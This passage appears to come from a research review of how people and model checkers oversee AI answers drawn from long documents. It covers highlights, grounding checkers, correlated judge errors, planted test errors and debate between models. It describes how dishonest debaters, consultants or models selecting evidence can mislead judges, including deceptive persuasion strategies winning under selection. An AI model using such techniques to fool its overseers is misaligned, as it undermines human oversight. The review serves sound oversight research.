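| Accuracy on right answers | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights cut checking time by about a quarter but raised the false acceptance rate from 28% to 45%. The wording was the same in both groups, so the highlights must have made the wrong answers more convincing. Based on a rough calculation from the spread of the scores, the loss on wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain on right answers could easily be.

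Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. Their figures, taken at face value, imply that this holds when more than about 75% of the answers are right. But that threshold treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad, highlights help only when the model is right more than about 96% of the time.

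These questions were short enough to read in full, and many of the errors were in reasoning. A highlight can correctly show that a number came from the question even if the model then used it in the wrong calculation. The study is therefore better evidence of how highlights affect people's willingness to accept an answer than of how well highlights help someone search a long file.

### Showing unsupported claims and missing topics

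An interface can also draw attention to problems. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's answer and the source papers into separate claims, matches them, and marks claims in the answer that lack support and claims in the papers that the answer left out. In a test, 26 NASA researchers edited model-written texts about four papers on Mars exploration. Each did one task with *PaperTrail* and another with ordinary links to source passages.

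Average trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but the researchers edited the text no more than they did with ordinary links. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged draft, the average was 0.73 with ordinary links and 0.75 with *PaperTrail*. They also found the new interface harder to use. More than half mentioned a lack of time, since the instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task and the system was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint."

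The measure of editing is crude, because rewriting the style of a page counts as much more editing than verifying the whole page and correcting one false number. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not measure how many errors remained in the final texts. The study is good evidence that warnings can make people more sceptical, but weak evidence about whether warnings help them find errors.

In *PaperTrail*, the reader still sees the evidence as a list. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the links between claims and evidence the same and changed only how the documents were arranged on the screen. Eighteen people used three layouts to check summaries of 60 news articles at a time. One layout was a plain list, another placed documents according to the part of the summary they related to, and the third put documents on similar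 subjects near one another.

People answered 6.33 of 10 questions correctly with the list and 8.61 with either map. They took 12.3 minutes with the list, 10.7 with the map that grouped articles by subject, and 8.2 with the map that arranged them by their relation to the summary. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from two questions about which topics the articles covered and how many articles discussed a given topic. The share of correct answers to those questions rose by 56 to 78 percentage points. Only the subject map showed any gain in finding a claim that the articles contradicted, and the evidence for that gain was weak. Neither map reliably helped people find a claim that had no support.

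The maps may therefore be more useful for finding omissions than for judging individual claims. In a demonstration by Xu and colleagues, 26 of the 60 articles formed a cluster about science far from every sentence in the summary, so the reader could see that the summary had skipped the whole subject. Such patterns were easy to spot because each test collection combined two very different topics, such as crime and sport, but a single missing clause in a contract would not form a cluster.

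### Effort and confirmation bias

Skipping a check can be reasonable. In a study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, the participating researchers weighed the effort of checking against the expected gain, and they did check when a detail was central to their work. But they judged the chance of an error partly by how the answer looked. Chatbots often opened by paraphrasing the question and listed sources with suitable titles, which made an answer seem relevant before anyone had read the sources. A reviewer may also give too little weight to the harm an error could do, since checking takes the reviewer's time but a client may suffer the loss.

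More time does not necessarily solve this. In one of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 106 freelancers each answered 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time and the freelancers 73% to 74%, so they would have done as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Ten people who worked without GPT-4's answers averaged 73%.

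When GPT-4 was wrong, people's confidence in its answer tended to rise as they researched it, though by less than when it was right. This happened even in a group that earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have become more confident in its conclusion each time they confirmed one. Someone checking a model's report on a contract could make the same mistake when they reach a bad citation after nine good ones.

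The questions needed expertise as well as research, so participants may have failed partly because they lacked skill. GPT-4 also gave half the participants a list of things to look up, but the list did not improve their results. Experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help.

### Fetching evidence or recommending a verdict

Irons and colleagues conclude that an aid that finds evidence is safer than one that recommends a decision. They connect this to older research on automation, which found that people who hand over a decision lose track of the situation and become worse at noticing errors. An aid that only gathers information leaves its users to make the comparison themselves.

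In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims with a search engine, a model's explanations or both. People with explanations worked faster than those with search results and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the explanations too much when these were wrong. Giving people both was no better than giving them search results alone, so adding evidence to a model's verdict may not stop people from relying too much on it when it is wrong.

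Explanations for and against a claim reduced this over-reliance, but people who read them still did not do significantly better than people who used the search engine. In a separate experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues similarly found that reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not significantly more accurate overall.

The highlighting study is the clearest evidence against the conclusion. Highlights only point to facts in the input, yet they raised false acceptance by 17 points. In the study by Ding and colleagues, random citations also increased trust, although they contained no evidence for the answers. A highlight or citation suggests that a claim has support, and a reader who doesn't check it may take it as a recommendation to accept the claim.

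In the CSIRO experiment, by contrast, participants had only the passages to judge the answer by, so they had to compare the two. A search program, rather than the model that wrote the answer, chose the passages, so they could include text that contradicted a wrong answer. A model that picks its own evidence can leave such text out, and the trained model in the study by Wen and colleagues selected real passages that seemed to support wrong answers. None of these experiments compared passages chosen by the answering model with passages chosen independently, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on independent selection.

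The case for fetching evidence is therefore fairly strong when the overseer reads a passage chosen by a separate program and that passage is enough to judge the claim. The case is weak for citations that nobody opens, and for lists and summaries whose evidence is spread across the input. A sensible design would show the passage itself next to the claim and withhold any verdict until the overseer has made an initial judgement.

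### Rare errors and planted ones

Wrong answers were common in these experiments. They made up 30% of the answers in the CSIRO study, half of the pool in the highlighting study and a quarter of GPT-4's answers in the research by Recchia and colleagues. A good model makes far fewer mistakes on routine work, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

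*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) reports further experiments in which people could distinguish rare targets from their surroundings just as well as common ones, but were more inclined to answer that no target was present. If the same happens with text, a reviewer who has just approved 200 correct claims will need stronger evidence to reject the next one. False acceptance rates measured when errors are frequent would then underestimate the rates in everyday use.

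Threats are rare in airport luggage, so airports use software called threat image projection to insert pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real luggage. If the screener reports the inserted object, the system reveals that it was a test. It also records any that the screener misses. This measures each screener's performance and ensures that screeners see threat images regularly.

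The 2007 experiments offer some evidence that this kind of practice works. Several other attempts to reduce the misses failed, but short periods with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep catching targets once they became rare again. These periods worked by making people more willing to report a target, so they can also increase false alarms. Evidence from real checkpoints is harder to get because nobody knows how many real weapons pass unnoticed.

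An overseer could likewise plant errors in a model's report by changing some of its claims before a reviewer sees it. This would work with the CSIRO researchers' method, in which a model writes plausible errors and a person edits them to match the rest of the text. If 10 of 1,000 claims are wrong, adding 100 false ones raises the share of errors from 1% to about 10%. The overseer has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them afterwards, or they will corrupt the report.

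Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 40 planted errors, or 75%, and finds 15 real ones. If real errors are equally easy to catch, there were about 20 of them, and about 5 are left. With only 40 planted errors, though, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%, which would leave between 2 and 10 real errors. The estimate will also be too low if the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones.

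Most planted errors are false statements, so they don't show whether a reviewer would notice an omission. To test this, the overseer can delete a true and important sentence from a summary, along with its citation.

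## Having other models read the input

An overseer who can't read a whole input can have other models read it. One way is to divide the input into pieces and have a model summarise them in steps small enough for a person to check. The other is to give the whole input to a second model, which looks for errors in the first model's answer and reports them to a person.

### Summarising a book in small steps

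Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried the first approach at OpenAI. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, with an average length of more than 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so the work went in steps:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens.
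3. The program joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries, and the same model summarises the result.
4. The program joins up to eight of the new summaries, the model summarises those, and this continues until one summary covers the whole book.

At every step the model also receives earlier summaries from the same level, so that a passage from the middle of the book makes some sense. People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two that it had written. The table shows what they saw for a typical book.

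| Level | Summaries per book | What the rater reads |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | About 200 | About 600 tokens of the book |
| Second level | About 20 | 10 to 13 passage summaries |
| Third level | A few | Up to 8 second-level summaries |
| Whole book | 1 | The third-level summaries |

The researchers told raters to judge a summary only against the text in front of them, not against the part of the book which that text represented, so no rater had to read the book. At the lowest level, reading the passage took about 2.5 minutes and comparing two summaries took another 1.5, while reading a whole book took more than 12 hours. The raters could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books in the time that 100,000 of the small tasks required.

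To test the finished models, pairs of raters read 40 popular books from 2020 in full. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 on a scale of 1 to 7, and just over 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries were clearly worse than those written by people.

Those scores are now out of date, and current models can take in a whole novel at once. In *Attention Flows* (2026), nine models, all with context windows of more than 500,000 tokens, summarised 150 novels, the longest of which had 488,101 tokens. Dividing the input is still of interest because it gives a person something small to check.

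### What gets lost on the way up

A summary can be consistent with its passage but still misstate what happens in the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. That summary becomes part of the text to be summarised at the next level, so a rater there would have no reason to object to a summary that repeated the mistake.

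Such errors add up. Raters scored the whole-book summaries lower than the summaries at any single step. As a rough illustration, if each step keeps an important fact 90% of the time, the fact survives four steps only 66% of the time. Training on the upper levels didn't fix this. A model trained only on passages covering the first few thousand words and one summary of them did about as well on whole books as a model trained on every level. One possible reason is that raters agreed less with one another when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

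Summaries can lose facts even when they contain no mistakes. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds up through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. A detail may also become important only later, as in a mystery. In a contract, clause 14 may grant a right that page 240 limits, and a summary of page 240 may omit the limit because it looks minor.

The tree of summaries lets a person trace an isolated fact from the final summary to the original passage. Wu and colleagues would also have liked to let raters consult the book whenever the summaries seemed confusing or contradictory, but they decided against it because the models had a short context and raters would have had more work.

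Dividing the input works better when the question can be answered for each piece separately. A 300-page contract would make about 320 passages of 600 tokens. To check that no clause lets the buyer terminate, a model could look for such a clause in every passage. If the whole clause falls within one passage, the model will miss it only by misreading that passage. The drawback is false alarms. If the model wrongly reports a termination clause in 1% of passages, a lawyer will have about three passages to read and dismiss, which is still much less than 300 pages.

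### Readers who already know the book

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) measured the faithfulness of book summaries in *FABLES*. They avoided most of the work of inspection by hiring 14 people who had already read the books for pleasure. The researchers chose 26 novels published in 2023 or 2024 so that the models would not have seen them in training. Five models summarised the books by merging summaries of smaller parts. GPT-4 then split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers judged each claim and quoted evidence from the book.

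Readers rated 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, compared with 78% for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, 72% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 69% for Mixtral. About half of the unfaithful claims contradicted the book only indirectly, so a reader had to combine or interpret several events to reject them. Readers also complained of omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and in 65% to 85% of the other models'. Claude 3 Opus, which took in up to 180,000 tokens at a time, gave too much weight to the book's ending in about a fifth of its summaries.

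The judging cost $5,200, or $40 per summary. Even people who knew the book needed about 11 hours to judge five summaries of it. A lawyer who negotiated a contract could check a summary of it in the same way, but this wouldn't work for a weekend of warehouse video that nobody has watched.

Newer models still add unsupported claims. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how often models hallucinate when they summarise supplied documents. The latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, all higher than the 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Progress in general ability has therefore not reliably reduced this kind of error.

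### Judging half of a summary

In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could save effort by judging only part of a summary. Three people judged every clause-sized unit in 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. The researchers then recalculated the scores from random subsets of these judgements.

When raters judged only half of the units, the ranking of the summaries had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full ranking, which means roughly 89% to 95% of pairs of summaries came out in the same order. Scores varied 30% to 40% more between raters than when they judged all the units. On the stories, judging small units reduced the typical spread between raters to 6.8 points out of 100, from 18.5 when they gave each summary a single overall score.

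The score for half of a summary therefore predicts the score for the whole fairly well when errors are common, as they were in these summaries. Krishna and colleagues warn that this may not work for summaries with very few errors, because checking only part of a summary can easily miss them, as spot-checks usually do.

A bigger drawback for long inputs is that this method reduces the number of judgements but not the amount of reading. Almost all of the raters who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the entire source first. In a related test, raters took about 116 seconds on each of the first five units, compared with 41 seconds on a typical unit. The sources averaged only 3,000 to 5,000 words. With a 300-page contract, a rater would spend 25 to 50 hours reading before judging the first claim, and skipping half of the claims would hardly change the total time.

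### Automatic grounding checkers

A grounding checker takes the entailment test used for citations and applies it to any claim and document. Some checkers are small models trained on artificial examples, and others are general language models that follow written rules. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) uses typical rules. The checker must use only the supplied passages, call a claim supported only if the passages establish all of it, and call it refuted if they contradict any part.

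This scheme works badly for claims that something is absent from the input. *RankJudge* (2026) prompts a checker to skip such claims unless the document directly contradicts them, because "absence is not verifiable at claim granularity". A high score from such a checker would be no evidence that "no clause allows the buyer to terminate" was true.

Hobbs and Hinson tested checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a set of 29,320 human-labelled claims. They tested two commercial models separately, and then their own system, which combines three models and counts evidence against a claim only when two of them agree.

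| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 89% | 67% |
| Second model alone | 88% | 66% |
| Combined system | 82% | 77% |

The combined system's balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, was 79.5%, about equal to the best single model on the public leaderboard. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they published its verdict on every claim, so others can check the score.

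A checker that accepts about a third of false claims can still make a person's checking much more efficient. In the 40-claim report from the discussion of spot-checks, which has two false claims, a checker like the first model would flag about one of the false claims and four of the true ones. If its misses are independent, there is an 89% chance that it flags at least one false claim. A lawyer who checks five or six flagged claims is therefore likely to find an error, whereas five random checks find one only 24% of the time.

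An answer can also be correct when the page it cites doesn't support it, or wrong when the page seems to. In *PageRecall* (2026), a model answered 41 multiple-choice questions about scientific papers, and the same model then checked each answer against the page it cited. It labeled 25 answers supported, of which 22 were correct, and 16 unsupported, of which 15 were correct. Withholding the unsupported answers would have cut the share of questions answered correctly from 90% to 54%. The sample is small, but in this test a bad citation was clearly a poor sign that the answer was wrong.

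### Checkers and critics on long inputs

Two thirds of the claims in LLM-AggreFact come with documents of fewer than 400 words. Early checkers did badly on whole books. Kim and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus the full text of seven novels and had it verify claims one at a time. Its F1 score for unfaithful claims, which combines the share of them it caught with the share of the claims it flagged that were unfaithful, was 58%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 39% with the full text and about 25% with only retrieved passages or the readers' quotations, probably because short excerpts left out too much context.

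*LongNovel* (2026) tested whether newer models could tell if a summary of part of a novel contained errors. Half of the summaries did, including some errors made by models and some inserted by the researchers. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%.

| Checker | 16,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 83% |
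| MiniCheck-7B | 50% | 31% |

MiniCheck-7B, a small model built for checking short documents, was useless at these lengths. The larger models remained well above chance, and the best showed no decline. Only 100 summaries were tested at the longest length, so the margin of error is about 8 or 9 points. Also, 100,000 tokens is only about half of a 300-page contract. Newer models probably do better, but these results don't justify accepting a long summary just because one checker passed it.

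Dividing the work did not reliably help. The researchers cut the summaries and novels into matching pieces and passed a summary only if every piece passed. At 100,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 scored 75% this way, and DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 50%. A long summary has many pieces, so even a modest rate of false alarms per piece will make almost every summary fail.

A model critic flags possible errors and explains them, as automated code reviewers do. This can greatly reduce how much a person has to inspect. If a critic flags clause 31 as suspending the buyer's right to terminate, the lawyer can read that clause and decide. But if the critic finds nothing, the lawyer has only another absence claim.

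Some checkers in *LongNovel* gave explanations that "corrected" a sentence to the same sentence, or described an error and then concluded that there was none. Others treated a fair paraphrase or the omission of a minor detail as a mistake. A person can dismiss many of these complaints quickly if the critic quotes the text. Without the quotation, the explanation may simply persuade them, as the explanations in the CSIRO experiment did. Critics are also likely to be worse at reporting omissions, since the models that Fox and colleagues tested did little better than chance when a fact was missing from a medical note.

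### Whether a checker uses the image

A checker may also reach its verdict without properly using the input. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, tested this on nine models that judge written reasoning about images. For example, if a bar in a chart stands at 30 and the reasoning gives it as 40, they change the bar to 40, leave the text alone, and see whether the judge's verdict changes. As a control, they re-encode the original image without changing its content. The grounding score is the share of verdicts that change after the edit minus the share that change after the re-encoding, so a judge that ignores the image scores 0.

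They also ran a detection test, which measures how often the judge, given the original image, scores correct reasoning above the version with the planted error. A judge that ignores the image should succeed at most half the time.

Together, the two tests can be used to estimate how many edits a judge misses. Suppose a judge detects 80% of planted errors, and its verdict changes after 45% of edits and 5% of re-encodings. Its grounding score is 40%. The judge could read the original detail 80% of the time but acted on the edited one only 45% of the time, so it acted on 56% (45/80) of the edits it should have been able to read. In the study's two main datasets, the median was 54%. The estimate assumes that the image affects the verdict only through whether the judge's reading of it matches the claim.

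Khanbayov and Kurban mainly warn against taking a low grounding score as proof that a judge ignores images. The judge may have read the original image well but missed the edit, or detected the edit but relied on its expectations instead. In 6 of 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the grounding score was below 20% even though the judge detected planted errors more than half the time. Llama 3.2 Vision detected every planted error in one set of 22 science questions but had a grounding score of 0. The researchers found that a cut-off in the scoring had hidden some changes on that dataset, which can also make a low score misleading.

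They recommend always reporting the detection rate with the grounding score. Detection is more useful to an overseer because it is measured on the kind of image the checker will see in practice. Measuring it is also like planting errors in a report to test a human reviewer. Newer judges may be better at both. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most recent one tested, averaged 87% on detection and 70% on grounding. But each test used a single image, so the study provides little evidence about searching a large archive.

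### When checkers make the same mistakes

Adding a second checker helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of false claims. If their misses are independent, both miss the same claim 1% of the time (10% × 10%), so 10 out of 1,000 false claims would get past both. If they always miss the same claims, the second checker adds nothing, and 100 out of 1,000 would get past both.

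The phi coefficient measures where a pair of checkers falls in this range. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. To calculate it, the overseer needs claims whose truth is known. Say that a sample contains 100 false claims, and that both checkers miss 6, each misses another 4 alone, and both catch the other 86. Then

phi = (6 × 86 − 4 × 4) / (10 × 90) = 0.56.

The joint miss rate is 6%, six times what independence would predict.

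Strong models can make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies helped little, since frontier models' errors were about as correlated across providers as within the same one.

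With more than two checkers, researchers often convert the average correlation, φ, into a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of checkers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. People disagree about many of the test items, so the error rate may be lower on clearer questions.

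Panels can still help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but their combined verdict beat every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so using a different model added more than using a different prompt. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the number of effective votes and raised the majority's accuracy from 90% to 91.5%, but the three strongest models alone reached 93.3%. Greater independence doesn't help if the extra votes are wrong too often. In a simulation in *VStress* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the benefit of a five-way vote fell from 11 points to zero as errors became fully shared.

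These studies used short texts or artificial data. The nearest evidence on long inputs comes from *LongNovel*, where a vote among Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models did no better than the best of the three alone.

### Why people still have to check a sample

Agreement between checkers can't reveal the errors they share. In the example with 100 false claims, the checkers agree on 92, but without the right answers nobody can tell the 86 that both caught from the 6 that both missed. A third model asked for the right answers may make the same mistakes. The model that wrote the report can make them too, and then the checkers will be worst at catching the errors it makes.

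The sample needs enough false claims to be informative. If 5% of claims are false, a person must check about 2,000 to find 100. Planting errors takes less work, but planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones and make the checkers look better or more independent than they are.

An overseer who mainly wants to know how many errors every checker misses can skip estimating the correlation and sample the claims that every checker passed. If a person checks 300 such claims and finds no errors, the 3/b rule puts the remaining error rate below about 1%. The person has to judge each claim from the input itself, without seeing the checkers' explanations.

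## Debate before a judge who has not read the input

Debate rewards a model for exposing another model's mistakes, whereas a model that only checks another's report has no particular incentive to look hard for them. Two models that have both read the input defend different answers before a judge who has not, and each scores only if the judge picks its answer. Both can show the judge small parts of the input, so if one leaves out a passage that would weaken its case, the other can win by showing it.

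In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two models state their answers and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it holds, a model that practises against copies of itself should learn to tell the truth, because false answers lose. Irving and colleagues think the claim should be tested in each setting. They also require that whatever the models reveal of the input is genuine, because a debate about a coin flip is useless if the coin stays hidden.

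Debate can greatly reduce the work of checking a claim that something is absent, such as "no clause in this 300-page contract allows the buyer to terminate." An opponent that knows of such a clause shows it to the judge, who then reads one clause instead of 300 pages. If the opponent shows nothing, the judge's confidence depends on how well the opponent searched.

Totals become cheaper to check too. Irving and colleagues describe a method for counting prime numbers that would also work for a claim that the buyer owes $4.1 million in all:

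1. The model gives separate totals for pages 1–150 and pages 151–300.
2. The judge confirms that the two add up to $4.1 million.
3. The opponent names the half whose total it considers wrong.
4. The model splits that half in two, and they continue until a single page is left for the judge to read.

Nine splits are enough for 300 pages. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the two parts must be wrong at every split, so an opponent that knows where the errors are can always lead the judge to a wrong page. (This assumes that each payment belongs to one page.)

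Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A judge with limited computing time can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking one model's evidence. By judging a debate between perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is thought to be much larger than NP. The researchers offer this result only as an analogy for human judges, who make mistakes.

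### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen lit pixels. One player named the correct digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, and the judge then picked whichever of the two digits looked more likely. The players could choose which pixels to reveal but not alter them. The liar could try all nine wrong digits on each image and won if the judge picked any of them.

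| Judge's accuracy | Six pixels | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Debate, liar need not name a digit | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| Debate, liar names a digit first | 88.9% | 85.2% |

Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to an answer, because a liar that could change its answer to fit the pixels already revealed was harder to refute. An overseer can do the same by having each model state its full answer before the debate.

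The players were search programs that could try out moves on the judge, so the figures show what nearly perfect players can do against one simple judge. When the liar still won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 5 was an 8. The researchers attribute this to a rule that players could reveal only lit pixels. Without that rule, an honest player could have refuted the 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke. Debaters who can only quote text have a similar problem when they need to show that something is missing from it.

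### Hidden stories and verified quotations

Later experiments used text, mostly the hard questions from QuALITY, with two possible answers each. In the hidden-passage protocol, the debaters read the story, while the judge sees only the question, the answers, the debaters' arguments and the passages they quote. A program searches the story for each quotation and marks exact matches as verified. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, a debater could invent a story that fits its answer without the judge being able to tell.

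Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so the judge can't infer the correct answer from the side it argues.

The earliest of these experiments let judges see the story for a limited time. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers and to pick up to three supporting passages for each. They gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the story. The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the passages. Adding the arguments did not help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the researchers added counter-arguments, selected the 16 best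 of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgement, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clearly positive result, in an experiment that hid the story entirely from the judges. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges could ask questions and chose when to stop. They were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were human, but not when GPT-4 replaced them. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much text per round as the human debaters, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates had already been quoted.

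Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate helped when the debaters were models. Each debater wrote 16 versions of every argument, and another model picked the most persuasive one. The debates lasted three rounds, with at most 900 words in total.

| Experiment | Correct after debate | Correct in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
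| Parrish and colleagues, two turns, judges had five minutes with the story | 72.2% | 74.8% with passages but no arguments |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% with no help |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | 76% | 54% with consultancy, 48% with no help |

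The figures for Parrish and colleagues count judges' abstentions (7% to 8% of cases) as incorrect. People who read the whole story without time pressure would have scored roughly 90% on these questions, so human judges in the best debates were nearly as accurate.

The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. When the article was hidden, debate also beat having the judge guess with neither the article nor a debate, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. But every judge did best when it read the article itself. Debate is therefore a somewhat worse substitute for reading the input when reading it is impractical for an overseer.

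### Why the results differ

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists three reasons Michael and colleagues gave for disagreeing with the earlier work. Their debates were longer, and their judges could not see the story at all but could ask questions. Later results count against the first and third reasons. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect from cutting the debate from three rounds to one, though their judges were models. Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy whether or not human judges could ask questions.

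That leaves the hidden story as the most likely of the three explanations. Judges who can search the text themselves have less to gain from debaters. The comparisons also differed, because the comparison group in the two-turn experiment already had passages chosen to support each answer. The experiment therefore measured only what arguments add to those passages. Khan and colleagues tested this with a model judge and found that accuracy was highest with quotations alone and lowest with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations helped the dishonest side.

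So the positive and negative results mostly agree. Much of the benefit seems to come from having opposing sides choose the evidence, and less from what they say about it. The amount of evidence matters less than who picks it. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in debates, yet their judges were wrong more often. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. There were only about 25 mistakes of each kind, so such percentages are rough.

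The debaters' skill also matters. When Khan and colleagues made models more persuasive, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancy. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) improved debaters' instructions either by keeping those that won the most debates or by keeping those that most often led the judge to the right answer. Selecting for wins gave equal or better accuracy on new questions, and accuracy fell less between the questions used for selection and the new ones. This is encouraging for training because a developer can count wins without an answer key. But in one run, instructions of a type labelled "deception" overtook those based on rational argument in the last two of 20 generations of selection, and some tests used as few as three questions.

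### A true quotation and the sentence after it

Suppose the question is whether a supplier may raise the price of steel brackets in the first year. Clause 22 of the contract reads: "Prices are fixed for the first twelve months. Goods made mainly of metal are exempt, and their prices follow the market each month."

The model arguing for "no" quotes the first sentence. The program finds it in the contract and marks it as verified. A judge who sees only that sentence has good reason to answer "no", and a dishonest consultant would quote nothing else. In a debate, the opponent quotes the second sentence, which the program also verifies, and points out that brackets are made of metal. The judge gets the right answer after reading two sentences of a 300-page contract.

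If the opponent has no such sentence to quote, its silence is evidence too. Say that the judge, having read the first sentence, thinks there is a 30% chance of a relevant exception somewhere in the contract. Say also that the opponent would find and quote an exception 90% of the time if there were one. When the opponent quotes nothing, the chance of an exception falls to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 4%.

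If the opponent found only half of all exceptions, the chance would still be 18%. Michael and colleagues suggest that their debaters needed fewer quotations than consultants did because a claim is already more credible when an informed opponent can't refute it.

But the judge has to give the opponent time to reply. In a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after the opening statements, which each side wrote without seeing the other's.

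### When the judge can see everything

If an opponent helps mainly by finding passages, debate should help less when the judge already has the whole input. Kenton and colleagues' mixed results on such tasks fit this. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the conditions under which debate still helps. A strong model solved programming problems or the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test. A weaker judge saw the problem and the solution and decided whether the solution was right. In consultancy, the strong model defended its solution. In debate, a critic also examined the solution and could agree or disagree with it.

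They scored the judges on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
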